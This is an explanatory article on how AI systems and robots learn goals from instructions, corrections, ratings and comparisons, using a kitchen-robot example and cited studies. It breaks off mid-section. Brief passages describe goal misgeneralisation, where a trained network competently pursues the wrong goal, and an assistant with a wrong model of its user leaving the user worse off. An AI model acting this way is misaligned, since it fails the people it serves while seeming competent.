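# How AI systems learn goals from human instruction and feedback, and how to tell whether they did

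## What a system can take away from human guidance

Learning from human guidance is machine learning in which people teach a system its task instead of programming every step. Guidance means anything a person does to tell the system what to do, such as giving an instruction, a correction, a rating, a demonstration or an answer to a question, or choosing between two attempts. Researchers have used it to train robot arms, game-playing programs and the language models behind chatbots. It appeals to them because trying to write down in advance everything that counts as good behaviour tends to leave something out. Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, told Quanta Magazine that she had often got stuck in San Francisco behind self-driving cars that had stalled to avoid something like a plastic bag. The cars were doing what their programmers had specified, which was to avoid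 collisions.

A system that behaves well while a person is teaching it may have learned the behaviour itself, the purpose the behaviour served, or a way to work out purposes from whatever the person says next. Observers can't tell which it learned until something about the situation changes.

### Basic terms

A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does, and today it is usually a neural network. A reward function gives behaviour a numerical score, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the total score. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a video game, where the policy takes in the screen image and picks a move, and the game's points are the reward.

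When nobody can write a suitable reward function, the system can learn from a demonstrator. Behavioural cloning trains the policy to predict the action the demonstrator took in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's actions, then trains a policy on that function.

Training makes lasting changes to a neural network's weights, the numbers inside it. A language model can also learn from its context window, the text in front of it during one conversation, without any change to its weights. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a YES or a NO, the model answers with a full sentence, and the user objects. With the objection in its context, a modern model can often produce the answer the user wanted. It won't have that lesson in a new conversation unless someone has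 stored it.

Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it gets better at learning new ones. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained a simulated assistant to help a partner collect fruit. Only the partner knew whether to collect lemons or plums, so the assistant had to infer this by watching the partner. The assistant's weights changed only after each round, and the next round might call for the other fruit. Because remembering the previous fruit didn't help, training improved the assistant's ability to infer which one to collect.

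### Three robots and a shelf of mugs

Suppose a woman with a bad shoulder teaches three household robots to empty the dishwasher. For a week she gives them the same lessons, showing them that mugs go on the lower left shelf. She doesn't tell them she chose that shelf because it is the only one she can reach. By the end of the week, each robot puts every mug where she wants it.

The shelf robot has kept a *stored outcome*, the end state she approved, and it repeats that outcome whether or not the outcome still serves its purpose. The reach robot has kept a *goal*, a criterion that ranks possible results, including ones that never came up in the lessons. Under this criterion, a place within her reach ranks above a place outside it. The revising robot has kept a *goal-learning procedure*, a way of turning new guidance into a revised view of the goal. Its current view may be "lower left shelf"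 or "within her reach", but unlike the other two robots, it will use her next correction to revise that view.

Now suppose a carpenter rehangs the cabinets, so that the lower left shelf is above her head and the only low shelf is on the right. The shelf robot keeps filling the lower left shelf competently, but this no longer helps her. The reach robot switches to the right-hand shelf without being told, because that place now ranks highest. The revising robot may make the shelf robot's mistake once. When she tells it, "Not up there, I can't lift my arm that far," it revises its view of the goal to keeping things within her reach, so it moves the plates and glasses down as well.

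A system that learns from feedback is easily mistaken for one that has a goal. If a robot responds to her correction by putting mugs on the right-hand shelf from then on but leaves the glasses overhead, it has only replaced one stored outcome with another and still has no goal.

When her shoulder heals, the shelf robot carries on as before. If the reach robot tracks her current reach, every shelf is now within reach and the criterion no longer picks one. If it stored a maximum height when she was injured, it keeps the mugs low even though she has recovered. Either way, it can't learn that she would now like the mugs by the kettle and the low shelf free for pans. The revising robot can learn that, but only if she tells it or it asks.

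According to Quanta Magazine, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell sees two major challenges for machines that learn what people want: people's preferences change, and their behaviour is so far from rational that the preferences behind it are hard to reconstruct. Both challenges affect the revising robot, so it is not always the best of the three. Good guidance can change its view, but so can a visitor's joke or a correction that it misreads. In a kitchen that never changes, the shelf robot is more predictable.

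### Why the lessons fit all three

Nothing in the week of lessons separates these robots, and a little algebra shows why. Robotics researchers often write reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a scene. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) does so too, with the weights standing for what a particular user cares about. Give the mug task two features. Let *s* be 1 when a mug stands on the lower left shelf and 0 otherwise, and let *r* be 1 when it stands within her reach and 0 otherwise. The reward for a placement is then

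R = *a·s* + *b·r*

where *a* and *b* are the weights. In the old kitchen the lower left shelf is the only one she can reach, so *s* equals *r* for every shelf, and the formula collapses to (*a* + *b*)·*s*. The lessons can pin down the total of the two weights but not the split. The shelf robot (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) and the reach robot (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) give every placement the same score, and a thousand more demonstrations in that kitchen would not change this. After the carpenter's visit *s* and *r* come apart, and a single mug shows which robot she has.

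Real robots have the same problem. Quanta Magazine describes a two-armed robot in Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin that watches a person set a fork to the left of a plate. At first it cannot tell whether forks go to the left of plates or on that particular spot on the table, but newer algorithms let it learn the pattern after a few demonstrations. The plate has to move between demonstrations, because otherwise both interpretations still fit.

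It is even harder to tell the reach robot from the revising robot, because they may make identical placements until they receive new guidance. They differ in how their placements change afterwards, and lessons with one fixed goal never require such a change. When several solutions fit the lessons, which one a network learns depends on its design and the training method. Goal misgeneralisation is when a network trained with a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations.

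A teacher can resolve the ambiguity between shelf and reach by changing the scene or by giving the reason. FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, takes the second approach. When a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds the laptop to the robot's list of features, widens that feature to electronics in general, and removes features that no longer matter. Widening the feature moves the robot from learning an outcome towards learning a goal. On a simulated navigation task that required only this widening, FLEX scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 (the worst possible route) to 1 (the best), while a rival method that can only add features scored 0.59. The experimenters also gave a simulated robot arm sequences of five corrections and changed the objects on the table between them, so a correction could fix the behaviour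 in one scene and still leave an error that showed up in the next. FLEX learned the user's reward after one or two corrections and continued to perform well, while the rival methods got worse with more corrections.

However, the widening relies on the language model's common sense, which, according to the paper, works for widely held preferences but fails for personal ones. Most people want coffee kept away from electronics, but far fewer want their mugs kept low because of a shoulder problem.

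Even when a system works out the reason for a preference, that reason may not reach the robot. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) collected the reactions of 10 adults with paralysis to videos of an assistive robot, and used a language model to turn them into settings for its speed, its distance from the user and its notifications. The model first lists a default, the exceptions to it and a justification for each, for instance that the robot should stay further away because the user felt uncomfortable when it came close. It then compiles the list into decision trees, which contain yes-or-no questions and settings but not the justifications. A robot that runs on the trees alone would therefore keep its distance even after the discomfort had passed.

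### What each form of guidance costs the teacher

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and sorted feedback by what the person intends. People evaluate what the system did, instruct it, or describe something more general, such as a rule. They also give signals without meaning to. The survey by Zhang and colleagues adds video of a task with no record of the actions behind it, and the teacher's gaze, which shows what deserves attention. In the kitchen the main forms look like this:

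| Form | Example | What it asks of her |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Thumbs up for a mug on the shelf | Watching, then pressing a button |
| Comparison | "This attempt was better than that one" | Watching two attempts, then choosing |
| Correction | "Not up there, over here" | Noticing the mistake and imagining something better |
| Demonstration | Guiding the robot's arm to the shelf | Skill, time and physical access |
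| High-level goal | "Clear the dishwasher" | A goal that is easy to name |
| Description | "Daily things go where I can reach them" | Working out the rule behind the case |
| Unintended signal | A wince as she stretches | Nothing, though the system must interpret it |

Researchers have measured some of the time and effort that teaching takes, mostly in small studies. In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm to pick up a peg, take a measurement with a probe and wrap a cable. Guiding the arm by hand took an average of 17 to 24 seconds per demonstration, depending on the task, compared with 26 to 65 seconds with a joystick and 38 to 75 with hand gestures. Hand-guiding was also the least tiring overall, but the teacher has to be able to move the arm comfortably, and someone with a bad shoulder may not be able to. The robot kept only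 a stored outcome from each demonstration. It replayed the recorded movement under the conditions of the recording, and when the peg started somewhere else, the participant had to demonstrate again.

Each comparison takes little effort, but a system may need many of them. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose between clips one or two seconds long, and in which feedback on as little as 1% of the system's actions was enough. A team of labellers can handle that easily, but it can be a lot of work for a single user. Shankar and colleagues needed 153 comparisons to cover every pair of robot settings, and their participants had completed about 41 when they reached the 30-minute limit. The same participants finished a questionnaire in 4 minutes 10 seconds and gave free comments in 6 minutes 16 seconds. They found commenting less demanding, mentally and physically, than the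 questionnaire, although it took longer. The test put comparisons at a disadvantage, because a method that picks only the most informative pairs would have needed fewer, but Shankar and colleagues argue that even such methods demand too much of people with severe motor impairments.

Rating behaviour seems to take little effort. Eight people who did it for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) put their workload at 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. The same paper cites a review of preference-learning research from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of the proposed algorithms on people other than the authors. Much of what the field assumes about human teachers is therefore based on simulated ones.

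A rating saves effort but gives the system less information, because it indicates how good a result was and not what was wrong with it. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) shows how much this can matter in a task made of a chain of steps. A learner that sees only the reward may have to try every possible sequence. If the feedback identifies the first mistake, the learner can work out the correct steps one at a time. With ten steps and four options at each, this reduces the maximum number of attempts from about a million to 40.

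Several forms of guidance try to balance the teacher's effort against how much the system learns. *CueLearner* (2025) lets the teacher pick from a few options that indicate how an action should improve, which is nearly as easy as giving a score and tells the system more. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), users who described the improvement they wanted rated the method above pairwise comparison on every attribute in the survey, and they watched one attempt per judgement instead of two. Woodward and colleagues point out that someone teaching a robot to unload a dishwasher may only need to point at the right drawer. In the mug example, too, the woman's effort is a poor guide to how much the robot learns about her purpose. A full demonstration takes the most effort, but the robot still can't tell whether she wants the mugs on that particular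 shelf or just within her reach. If she says "I can't reach any higher", those few words indicate that she wants them within reach.

It also matters whether the person or the system starts the exchange. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 robot studies, many of them pilots with fewer than 25 participants, and reports a virtual reality experiment on how a robot should move around people. In the experiment, feedback that participants volunteered reflected their sense of safety better than feedback that the system requested.

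### From hand-given rewards to conversation

The earliest of these methods treated the person's signal as the reward itself. Zhang and colleagues trace that approach to 2001 and describe a 2011 system that counted a trainer's approval as +0.5, disapproval as −0.5 and silence as 0. It learned useful policies from consistent trainers and poorer ones from inconsistent trainers. Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 and later refined it with Andrew Ng. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between short clips to train a reward function for deep reinforcement learning, an approach that AI companies later applied to language models. The same year, John Laird and colleagues set out *interactive task learning* as a challenge for the field. They argued that because nobody can program every task in advance, an agent should be able to learn new tasks, and extend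 and correct the ones it has, through natural interaction with its user. Agents in this tradition have learned games and household tasks by instruction, some of them from a single example. Of all these research programmes, this one comes closest to aiming for the revising robot. Language models then made ordinary speech and behaviour easier to use. In *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024), Peng, Bobu and colleagues used a language model to infer from a person's behaviour which parts of a scene the person cared about, and to ask when it was unsure. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes training on the conversation itself, using a user's objection to an answer as a signal for changing the model's weights.

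## Turning instructions, corrections and ratings into evidence about a goal

The woman in the kitchen may give a thumbs-up because the mug is exactly where she wants it, or because it is closer to that spot than yesterday's mug was. A robot can't learn from her rating without assuming something about how she rates. Such an assumption is a *human model*, an account of how a person with a given goal would act, answer or give feedback. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that every method of learning a reward from people contains a human model.

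In 2020 Hong Jun Jeon and colleagues gave these models a common form. As Metz and colleagues explain, this form treats each kind of guidance as a choice from a set of options. When the woman compares two attempts, the options are those two attempts. When she guides the robot's arm, they are all the paths along which she could have guided it. The options she passed over matter as much as the one she took, so if she can reach only one shelf, choosing it reveals little about her goal.

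### Updating a belief about the goal

Suppose the carpenter has just rehung the cabinets, and the robot gives equal probability to two goals, "lower left shelf" and "within her reach". It holds up a mug, and she points to the low shelf on the right. Bayes' rule turns her gesture into a new belief:

P(*g* | *x*) = P(*x* | *g*) · P(*g*) / Σ P(*x* | *g′*) · P(*g′*)

*g* is a goal, *x* is what she did, P(*g*) is the probability the robot gave *g* before seeing *x*, and the sum runs over all the goals the robot considers. The human model gives P(*x* | *g*), the chance that she would do *x* if *g* were her goal.

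Most researchers fill that gap with the *noisily rational* model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people tend to choose what serves their goal, and that they slip more often when less is at stake. The chance of an action rises with the exponential of its value:

P(*x* | *g*) = exp(β · V(*x*, *g*)) / Σ exp(β · V(*x′*, *g*))

V(*x*, *g*) is the value of action *x* under goal *g*, and β, the rationality parameter, sets how consistently the person picks the better option. The person chooses at random when β = 0 and always picks the better option when β is infinite. De Peuter and Kaski (2022), in *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, note that the rule has repeatedly worked as a practical model of how people choose.

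Suppose the right-hand shelf is worth 2 more than the left one if she wants her mugs within reach, and 2 less if she wants them on the lower left shelf. With β = 1, she points right with probability e² / (e² + 1) = 0.88 under the first goal and 0.12 under the second. The robot started out treating the two goals as equally likely, so its belief that she wants the mugs within reach rises from 0.5 to 0.88. With β = 0.25, the two probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, and the same gesture raises that belief only to 0.62. The robot would then need four such gestures to reach 0.88.

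A wrong β matters less when the robot is inferring the values themselves. β and V appear in the formula only as a product, so an error in one rescales the other. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the robot assumes she is half as consistent as she really is, it infers values twice as large but still ranks the shelves correctly. The paper has to exclude people who never slip, because the reward is identifiable only when choices are noisy. Someone who always picks the better shelf reveals which one she prefers but not by how much.

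The rescaling is no longer harmless when the robot combines several kinds of guidance, because a wrong β for one kind gives that kind too much or too little weight relative to the others. People seem to give some kinds of guidance more reliably than others. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Bignold, Cruz and colleagues had 20 students help a simulated car build up enough speed to climb a hill. Ten approved or disapproved of each action, and ten told the car to go left or right. Both groups had two buttons and had heard the same explanation of the best strategy. The students who gave instructions were more accurate and used almost twice as large a share of their chances to advise. The groups were small, but the result is evidence against using a single β for ratings and instructions. *MAVRL* (2026), which learns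 one reward function from several types of feedback, sets β separately for comparisons and demonstrations.

### Two ways to read a rating

Noisy rationality describes choices between options. A rating is harder to interpret, and two older methods disagree about what it measures.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which treats a rating as a label on a recent action. The agent learns a function Ĥ(*s*, *x*) that predicts how the trainer would rate action *x* in situation *s*. After each rating, it corrects the prediction by a fraction of the error, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. TAMER assumes that the trainer has already considered long-term effects, so the agent doesn't add up future rewards as it would in ordinary reinforcement learning. Because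 people take a moment to react, the agent can spread the credit for a rating over the actions of the preceding second or so. Nine people taught TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines. The strongest Tetris programs of the time had learned nothing by that stage, though they cleared hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games.

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, proposed COACH, or Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. COACH takes a rating to express whether an action beats the agent's current behaviour. The technical name for this quantity is the advantage:

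A(*s*, *x*) = Q(*s*, *x*) − V(*s*)

Q is the expected total reward if the agent takes action *x* and then acts as usual, and V is the expected total reward if it acts as usual from the start. A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative rating makes it less likely, and no rating leaves its likelihood unchanged.

In the kitchen example, a single thumbs-up can mean different things under the two readings. Suppose the robot used to leave mugs on the worktop, and one day it puts a mug on the middle shelf, which she can just reach. She gives it a thumbs-up. The robot keeps using the middle shelf, and she stops commenting. Then it happens to try the low shelf, and she gives it another thumbs-up.

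- Under TAMER, both shelves have earned +1, so the robot concludes that the low shelf is *as good as* the middle one.
- Under COACH, the middle shelf is now the current behaviour, so the robot concludes that the low shelf is *better than* the middle one.

If she is rating improvement, COACH has learned the right thing. To teach a TAMER robot the same thing, she would have to start scolding it for the middle shelf, because TAMER skips its update when she is silent. Knox and Stone already suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so they wanted the predictor to keep adapting to new ratings.

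MacGlashan and colleagues tested the suspicion on people recruited online, who trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The participants rated each step from −50 to 50, but in the third round the dog took the same mediocre route regardless of their ratings. The first step of that route earned an average of +9.8 from people who had previously seen the dog do badly, −18.3 from those who had seen it take the mediocre route all along, and −10.8 from those who had seen it do well. A fixed rating scale can't explain why ratings of the same step depended on the dog's earlier behaviour. The −18.3 doesn't fit COACH well either, because a step that only matches current behaviour has an advantage of zero, yet people punished it. They seem to have judged the dog partly against its own past and partly against the best route.

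Which method learns better therefore depends on how the trainer gives feedback. Zhang and colleagues cite tests with synthetic feedback in which the methods' success depended heavily on whether the feedback was the kind they assumed. If the woman praises every acceptable placement, as TAMER expects, a COACH robot may keep strengthening a mediocre habit. Silence is just as ambiguous, because some trainers reward correct actions and ignore mistakes, while others punish mistakes and ignore correct actions. In one experiment the survey describes, researchers changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them how the agent would interpret it, and the agent did well only if its interpretation changed too.

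### Comparisons, the present default

A comparison removes one source of confusion, because both attempts are in front of the person at the same moment and a shifting standard affects them equally. The formula for reading it, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, is noisy rationality with a choice set of two:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) is the total reward of attempt A. If R(A) is 2 more than R(B) and β is 1, the person prefers A with probability 0.88, the same figure as for the pointing gesture. Training adjusts the reward function until the choices it predicts match those people made. Adding the same amount to the rewards of both attempts doesn't change the predicted probability, because it depends only on the difference between them.

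TAMER and COACH now belong mainly to the field's history. Researchers extended both to neural networks that learn from screen images, and Zhang and colleagues report that some of the resulting TAMER agents outplayed their trainers. But for language models, comparisons became so dominant that, according to Metz and colleagues, people often use "reinforcement learning from human feedback" to mean learning from pairwise preferences. A typical pipeline from 2026 trains a reward model on comparisons, freezes it, and uses reinforcement learning to tune the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model, but *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that it keeps the Bradley–Terry link between choices and differences in reward. Newer methods that learn from users' replies in a chat need yet another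 model of how people respond.

### When the person is still finding out

All of these models assume that the woman knows what she wants, but after the carpenter's visit she may not. She might try the mugs on one shelf for a few days and then on another, and a robot that mistakes her trials for settled preferences could stop her from finding the best place.

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied this using a simple game with four slot machines, each of which pays out with its own unknown probability. In each of 50 rounds, the user proposes a machine, but the assistant decides which one to play. Only the user sees the payout, so the assistant has to infer from the proposals which machine is best.

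The researchers trained assistants for different kinds of simulated user. One assistant assumed that the user already knew the best machine and only occasionally made a mistake. The table shows how much each assistant changed the user's total winnings compared with playing alone.

| Simulated user | Assistant with the right human model | Assistant that assumes the user already knows |
|---|---|---|
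| Usually plays the machine with the best record so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Plays each machine in proportion to the chance that it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours machines that might turn out well, with some randomness | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

With the wrong model, the assistant left four of the five users worse off than having no assistant. (The near-optimal user lost a little even with the right model, because the training only approximated the best assistant.) The harm starts when the assistant infers the payout probabilities. For some users, its estimate after five proposals was worse than the uninformed estimate it started with. Chan and colleagues also prove that if the user favors machines that paid out early and the assistant always plays the user's most frequent proposal,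 the pair can settle on an inferior machine and never leave it. Random mistakes don't cause this, because they average out over time.

In a version of the game where the assistant could act before the user, the assistant that accounted for the user's learning first tried machines for the user, then watched what the user chose, and then settled on a machine. The easiest user to help was the one who stays after a win and switches after a loss. This is a poor strategy for playing alone, but it reveals every payout to the assistant, and with help this user did nearly as well as the best unaided user. A roughly correct model of the user was sometimes enough. The assistant trained for the first user in the table also helped the next three, although the first user benefited only from the assistant trained for it.

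All the users were simple programs, so these effects may differ in size for people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) continues the work with weaker assumptions about how the person learns. It also tries to infer the reward itself, whereas Chan and colleagues only tried to help the user.

### Mistakes that all point the same way

Even people who know what they want make some of the same mistakes, and adding more labellers doesn't average these out. In one experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most then judged it more probable that she is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

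Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, measured how such errors affect a language model. They simulated labellers who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, on thousands of questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of cognitive bias. Training on these preferences reduced the model's rate of correct answers from 42.4% to about 1.7%, whichever fixed value of β the researchers chose.

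The Bradley–Terry formula explains why no fixed value of β worked. To predict that labellers will choose the biased answer 75% of the time, the reward model has to score it higher than the alternative by ln 3 / β, or about 1.1 when β is 1. A smaller β is meant to express less trust in the labellers, but here it only widens the gap, and the biased answer still scores higher.

Reinforcement learning then made things worse. A quarter of the labels were right, but far fewer of the answers were. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes the mechanism by splitting the learned reward into a true part and a spurious one:

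*r* = α·*q* + (1 − α)·*s*

Here *q* is how acceptable an answer really is, *s* is something labellers happened to reward, and α is the share of the reward that is genuine. Tuning multiplies the probability of each answer by the exponential of *r*/λ, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The spurious part of the reward gets the same exponential boost as the genuine part. The paper constructs a case in which this lowers the rate of acceptable answers, even though the reward seemed to predict acceptability in training.

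The remedy of Horter and colleagues is to give each comparison its own β. A second language model estimates the probability D that the labeller's choice reflects a bias, and the method sets

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* · (θ − D)))

so that β falls towards zero as D rises past the threshold θ, with *k* controlling how sharply. Suspect choices then hardly affect the reward model. Trained on the same labels, the language model now answered correctly 67.6% of the time. The gain depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 kinds it detected with over 85% accuracy, the share of correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points, and for the four where it did little better than guess, the rise was at most one point.

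Mistaken choices could be identified here because the questions had correct answers, which a preference about mugs doesn't have. If the woman keeps asking for an awkward shelf, a judge might attribute the request to habit when she actually likes the shelf. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices risks being paternalistic.

Differences between labellers cause a similar problem. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, when labellers differ in attentiveness, the Bradley–Terry model can yield the wrong reward even with unlimited data and no optimisation. For example, if some labellers check an answer's facts and others notice only its tone, the model fits a single reward to their combined judgements, and that reward may differ from the one careful evaluation would support.

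### Whether behaviour can separate goals from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a robot can't learn both a person's goal and their biases from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which stands for everything, including biases, that turns what the person wants into what they do. The person's behaviour is then p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

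Several explanations therefore fit the woman who puts her mugs on a low shelf. She may want them within reach and act sensibly. She may want nothing and move out of habit. She may value each movement of her arm for its own sake. Or she may want the mugs out of reach and always be wrong about how to achieve it. Rehanging the cabinets distinguished "lower left shelf" from "within her reach", but it can't distinguish these explanations. They would all still fit even if the robot knew what she would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, whatever the robot does, there is some reward function compatible with all her behavior under which the robot's loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

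Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and reward together. The habit explanation is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself. The explanation in which the woman is perfectly wrong is only two minus signs longer than the one in which she is sensible, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged. The explanation that people would find reasonable is probably longer than the habit one, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies. This last claim is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments, and the other results hold only for programming languages that meet the paper's definition of reasonable.

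Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge one another's wants and lapses every day and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. Noisy rationality makes one by requiring β to be positive. Because β and V appear only as a product, a woman with a negative β and reversed values would behave exactly like the sensible one. Requiring a positive β rules her out, which amounts to assuming that people on the whole act towards what they want. Asking the woman what she wants also requires an assumption, because her answer is one more piece of behaviour and the robot has to assume that she means it.

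A few such assumptions can make joint inference workable. De Peuter and Kaski built an assistant that only gives advice. It starts with limited families of possible goals and biases, and updates its beliefs about both with each action it sees. It models a person as first picking the best action they can think of, then switching to the assistant's suggestion with a probability that depends on how much better the suggestion looks to them. A rejected suggestion can therefore mean that the assistant has misjudged the goal or that the person misunderstands the problem. In simulations of planning a day trip and managing stock, users did better with the assistant that inferred biases than with one that ignored them. The simulated users' biases came from the family the assistant considered, but real people's biases may not. Researchers have since tried models of human behavior on players of Minecraft,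 a building game.

Far-fetched explanations are thus easy to rule out, and the serious mistakes come from plausible ones, such as mistaking a learner for someone who already knows, or a bias for a preference. Overlooking a false belief is another such mistake. Suppose the woman, who hasn't yet seen the new cabinets, calls from the next room, "Lower left shelf, as usual." A robot that assumes she knows the layout would treat this as strong evidence for that shelf and against what her reach suggested. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares how economists and computer scientists infer what people want, finds relatively little work on telling irrational beliefs apart from a limited ability to plan. It also warns that a model with the wrong explanation can fit past behaviour and still fail to predict how people will adapt to a new environment.

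## Building a policy that takes the goal as an input

Once the robot has inferred from the woman's gestures that her mugs belong on the low shelf on the right, it still has to put them there. If training fixed the old shelf as the goal in the network's weights, the robot will keep using that shelf until someone retrains the network. Many robots avoid this by taking the goal as an input, alongside the camera image. The same weights then work for many goals, and correcting the robot only requires changing the input.

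Researchers call such a network a *goal-conditioned policy* and write it as a distribution over actions:

π(*a* | *o*, *g*)

This is the probability that the policy takes action *a* when it observes *o* and its goal is *g*. An ordinary policy, π(*a* | *o*), has no goal input to change. A goal can be a set of coordinates, a picture of the finished scene or a sentence. It can come directly from the woman or from a program that infers what she wants, so the revising robot could consist of an inference program and a goal-conditioned policy that pursues the goal the program infers.

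### Learning from attempts that missed

A network that must reach many goals needs examples of success at many goals, and it has almost none at the start of training. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a puzzle in which an agent changes a row of bits, each 0 or 1, by flipping one per step until the row matches a target pattern. Every step without a match gets a reward of −1. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that starts by flipping bits at random will almost never hit the target, and it learns nothing from attempts in which every step scores −1.

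Their solution, hindsight relabelling, treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at another. They compare it to a hockey shot that misses the net on the right, which would have scored if the net had stood further over. Each goal *g* comes with a test *f*(*s*, *g*) that equals 1 if the state *s* satisfies the goal and 0 if it doesn't. Training then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a goal *g* and a starting state, and let the current policy act, with some random variation.
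2. Store each step of the attempt together with *g* and the reward under *g*, which is 0 if the test is passed and −1 otherwise.
3. Take a state that the attempt did reach, such as the last one, and find a goal *g′* that this state satisfies.
4. Store the same steps again with *g′* in place of *g*, and recalculate the rewards.
5. Train the network on a random sample of everything in the store.

Suppose the kitchen robot aims for the low shelf but leaves the mug on the worktop. With "low shelf" as the goal, every step of the attempt gets a reward of −1. If the goal is changed to "worktop" afterwards, the same movements end in success and give the network its first example of how to put a mug somewhere on request. Changing the goal is legitimate because it influences which movements the robot makes, but not what those movements do to the mug.

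A standard algorithm solved the puzzle with up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. Andrychowicz and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a point in the air. The arm learned none of these tasks without relabelling and almost perfected all three with it, although for lifting, half the training attempts had to start with the box already in the gripper. The most useful substitute goals were states reached a little later in the same attempt. The arm also learned faster when trained on many goals than when trained only on the one that mattered. Rewarding the arm for bringing the object closer to its target, a more obvious remedy, failed on every task, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box. On a physical robot, the lifting policy succeeded in two trials out of five, then in all five after retraining with small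 errors added to the box's position.

Relabelling is still in use, sometimes without a goal input. *OGPO* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cuts recorded robot demonstrations wherever the gripper opens or closes, treats the end of each piece as a goal, and rewards progress towards it. This is meant to help the robot recover from disturbances, such as an experimenter forcing the gripper open halfway through a task. But training uses these goals only to calculate rewards. The finished policy receives an instruction and camera images as before, so nobody can give it one of these intermediate states as a new goal.

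### What an end state leaves out

In the robot-arm experiments of Andrychowicz and colleagues, a goal was three numbers giving the position where an object should end up. Success depended only on whether the object ended up within some tolerance of that position. A kitchen robot with the goal of moving a mug to a shelf could therefore knock a glass onto the floor on the way and still succeed. Relabelling would even store an attempt that broke the glass as a good example of moving the mug to wherever it ended up.

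A target position also doesn't specify how the robot should get there. A reward of −1 per step favours speed, but the target position can't specify that the robot should carry a full cup slowly or keep its arm away from the woman's face.

A target position also leaves out the reason for choosing it, so if the carpenter moves the shelf, the policy will take the mug to where the shelf used to be. A policy that receives only target positions is the shelf robot with an adjustable target. The formal definition does allow looser goals. Andrychowicz and colleagues mention one that fixes a single coordinate and leaves the rest open, and "anywhere below 1.2 metres" would work the same way. It would cover every shelf within her reach, including any built later. But someone has to know that height is what matters, and a pass-or-fail test can't rank a convenient low shelf above an awkward one.

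### Coordinates, pictures or words

Language is the easiest format for most people, but it leaves out many details. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) point out in *π0.7* that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how a robot should grasp the handle. A picture of the desired result does, but someone has to produce it, and it also fixes details that nobody cares about.

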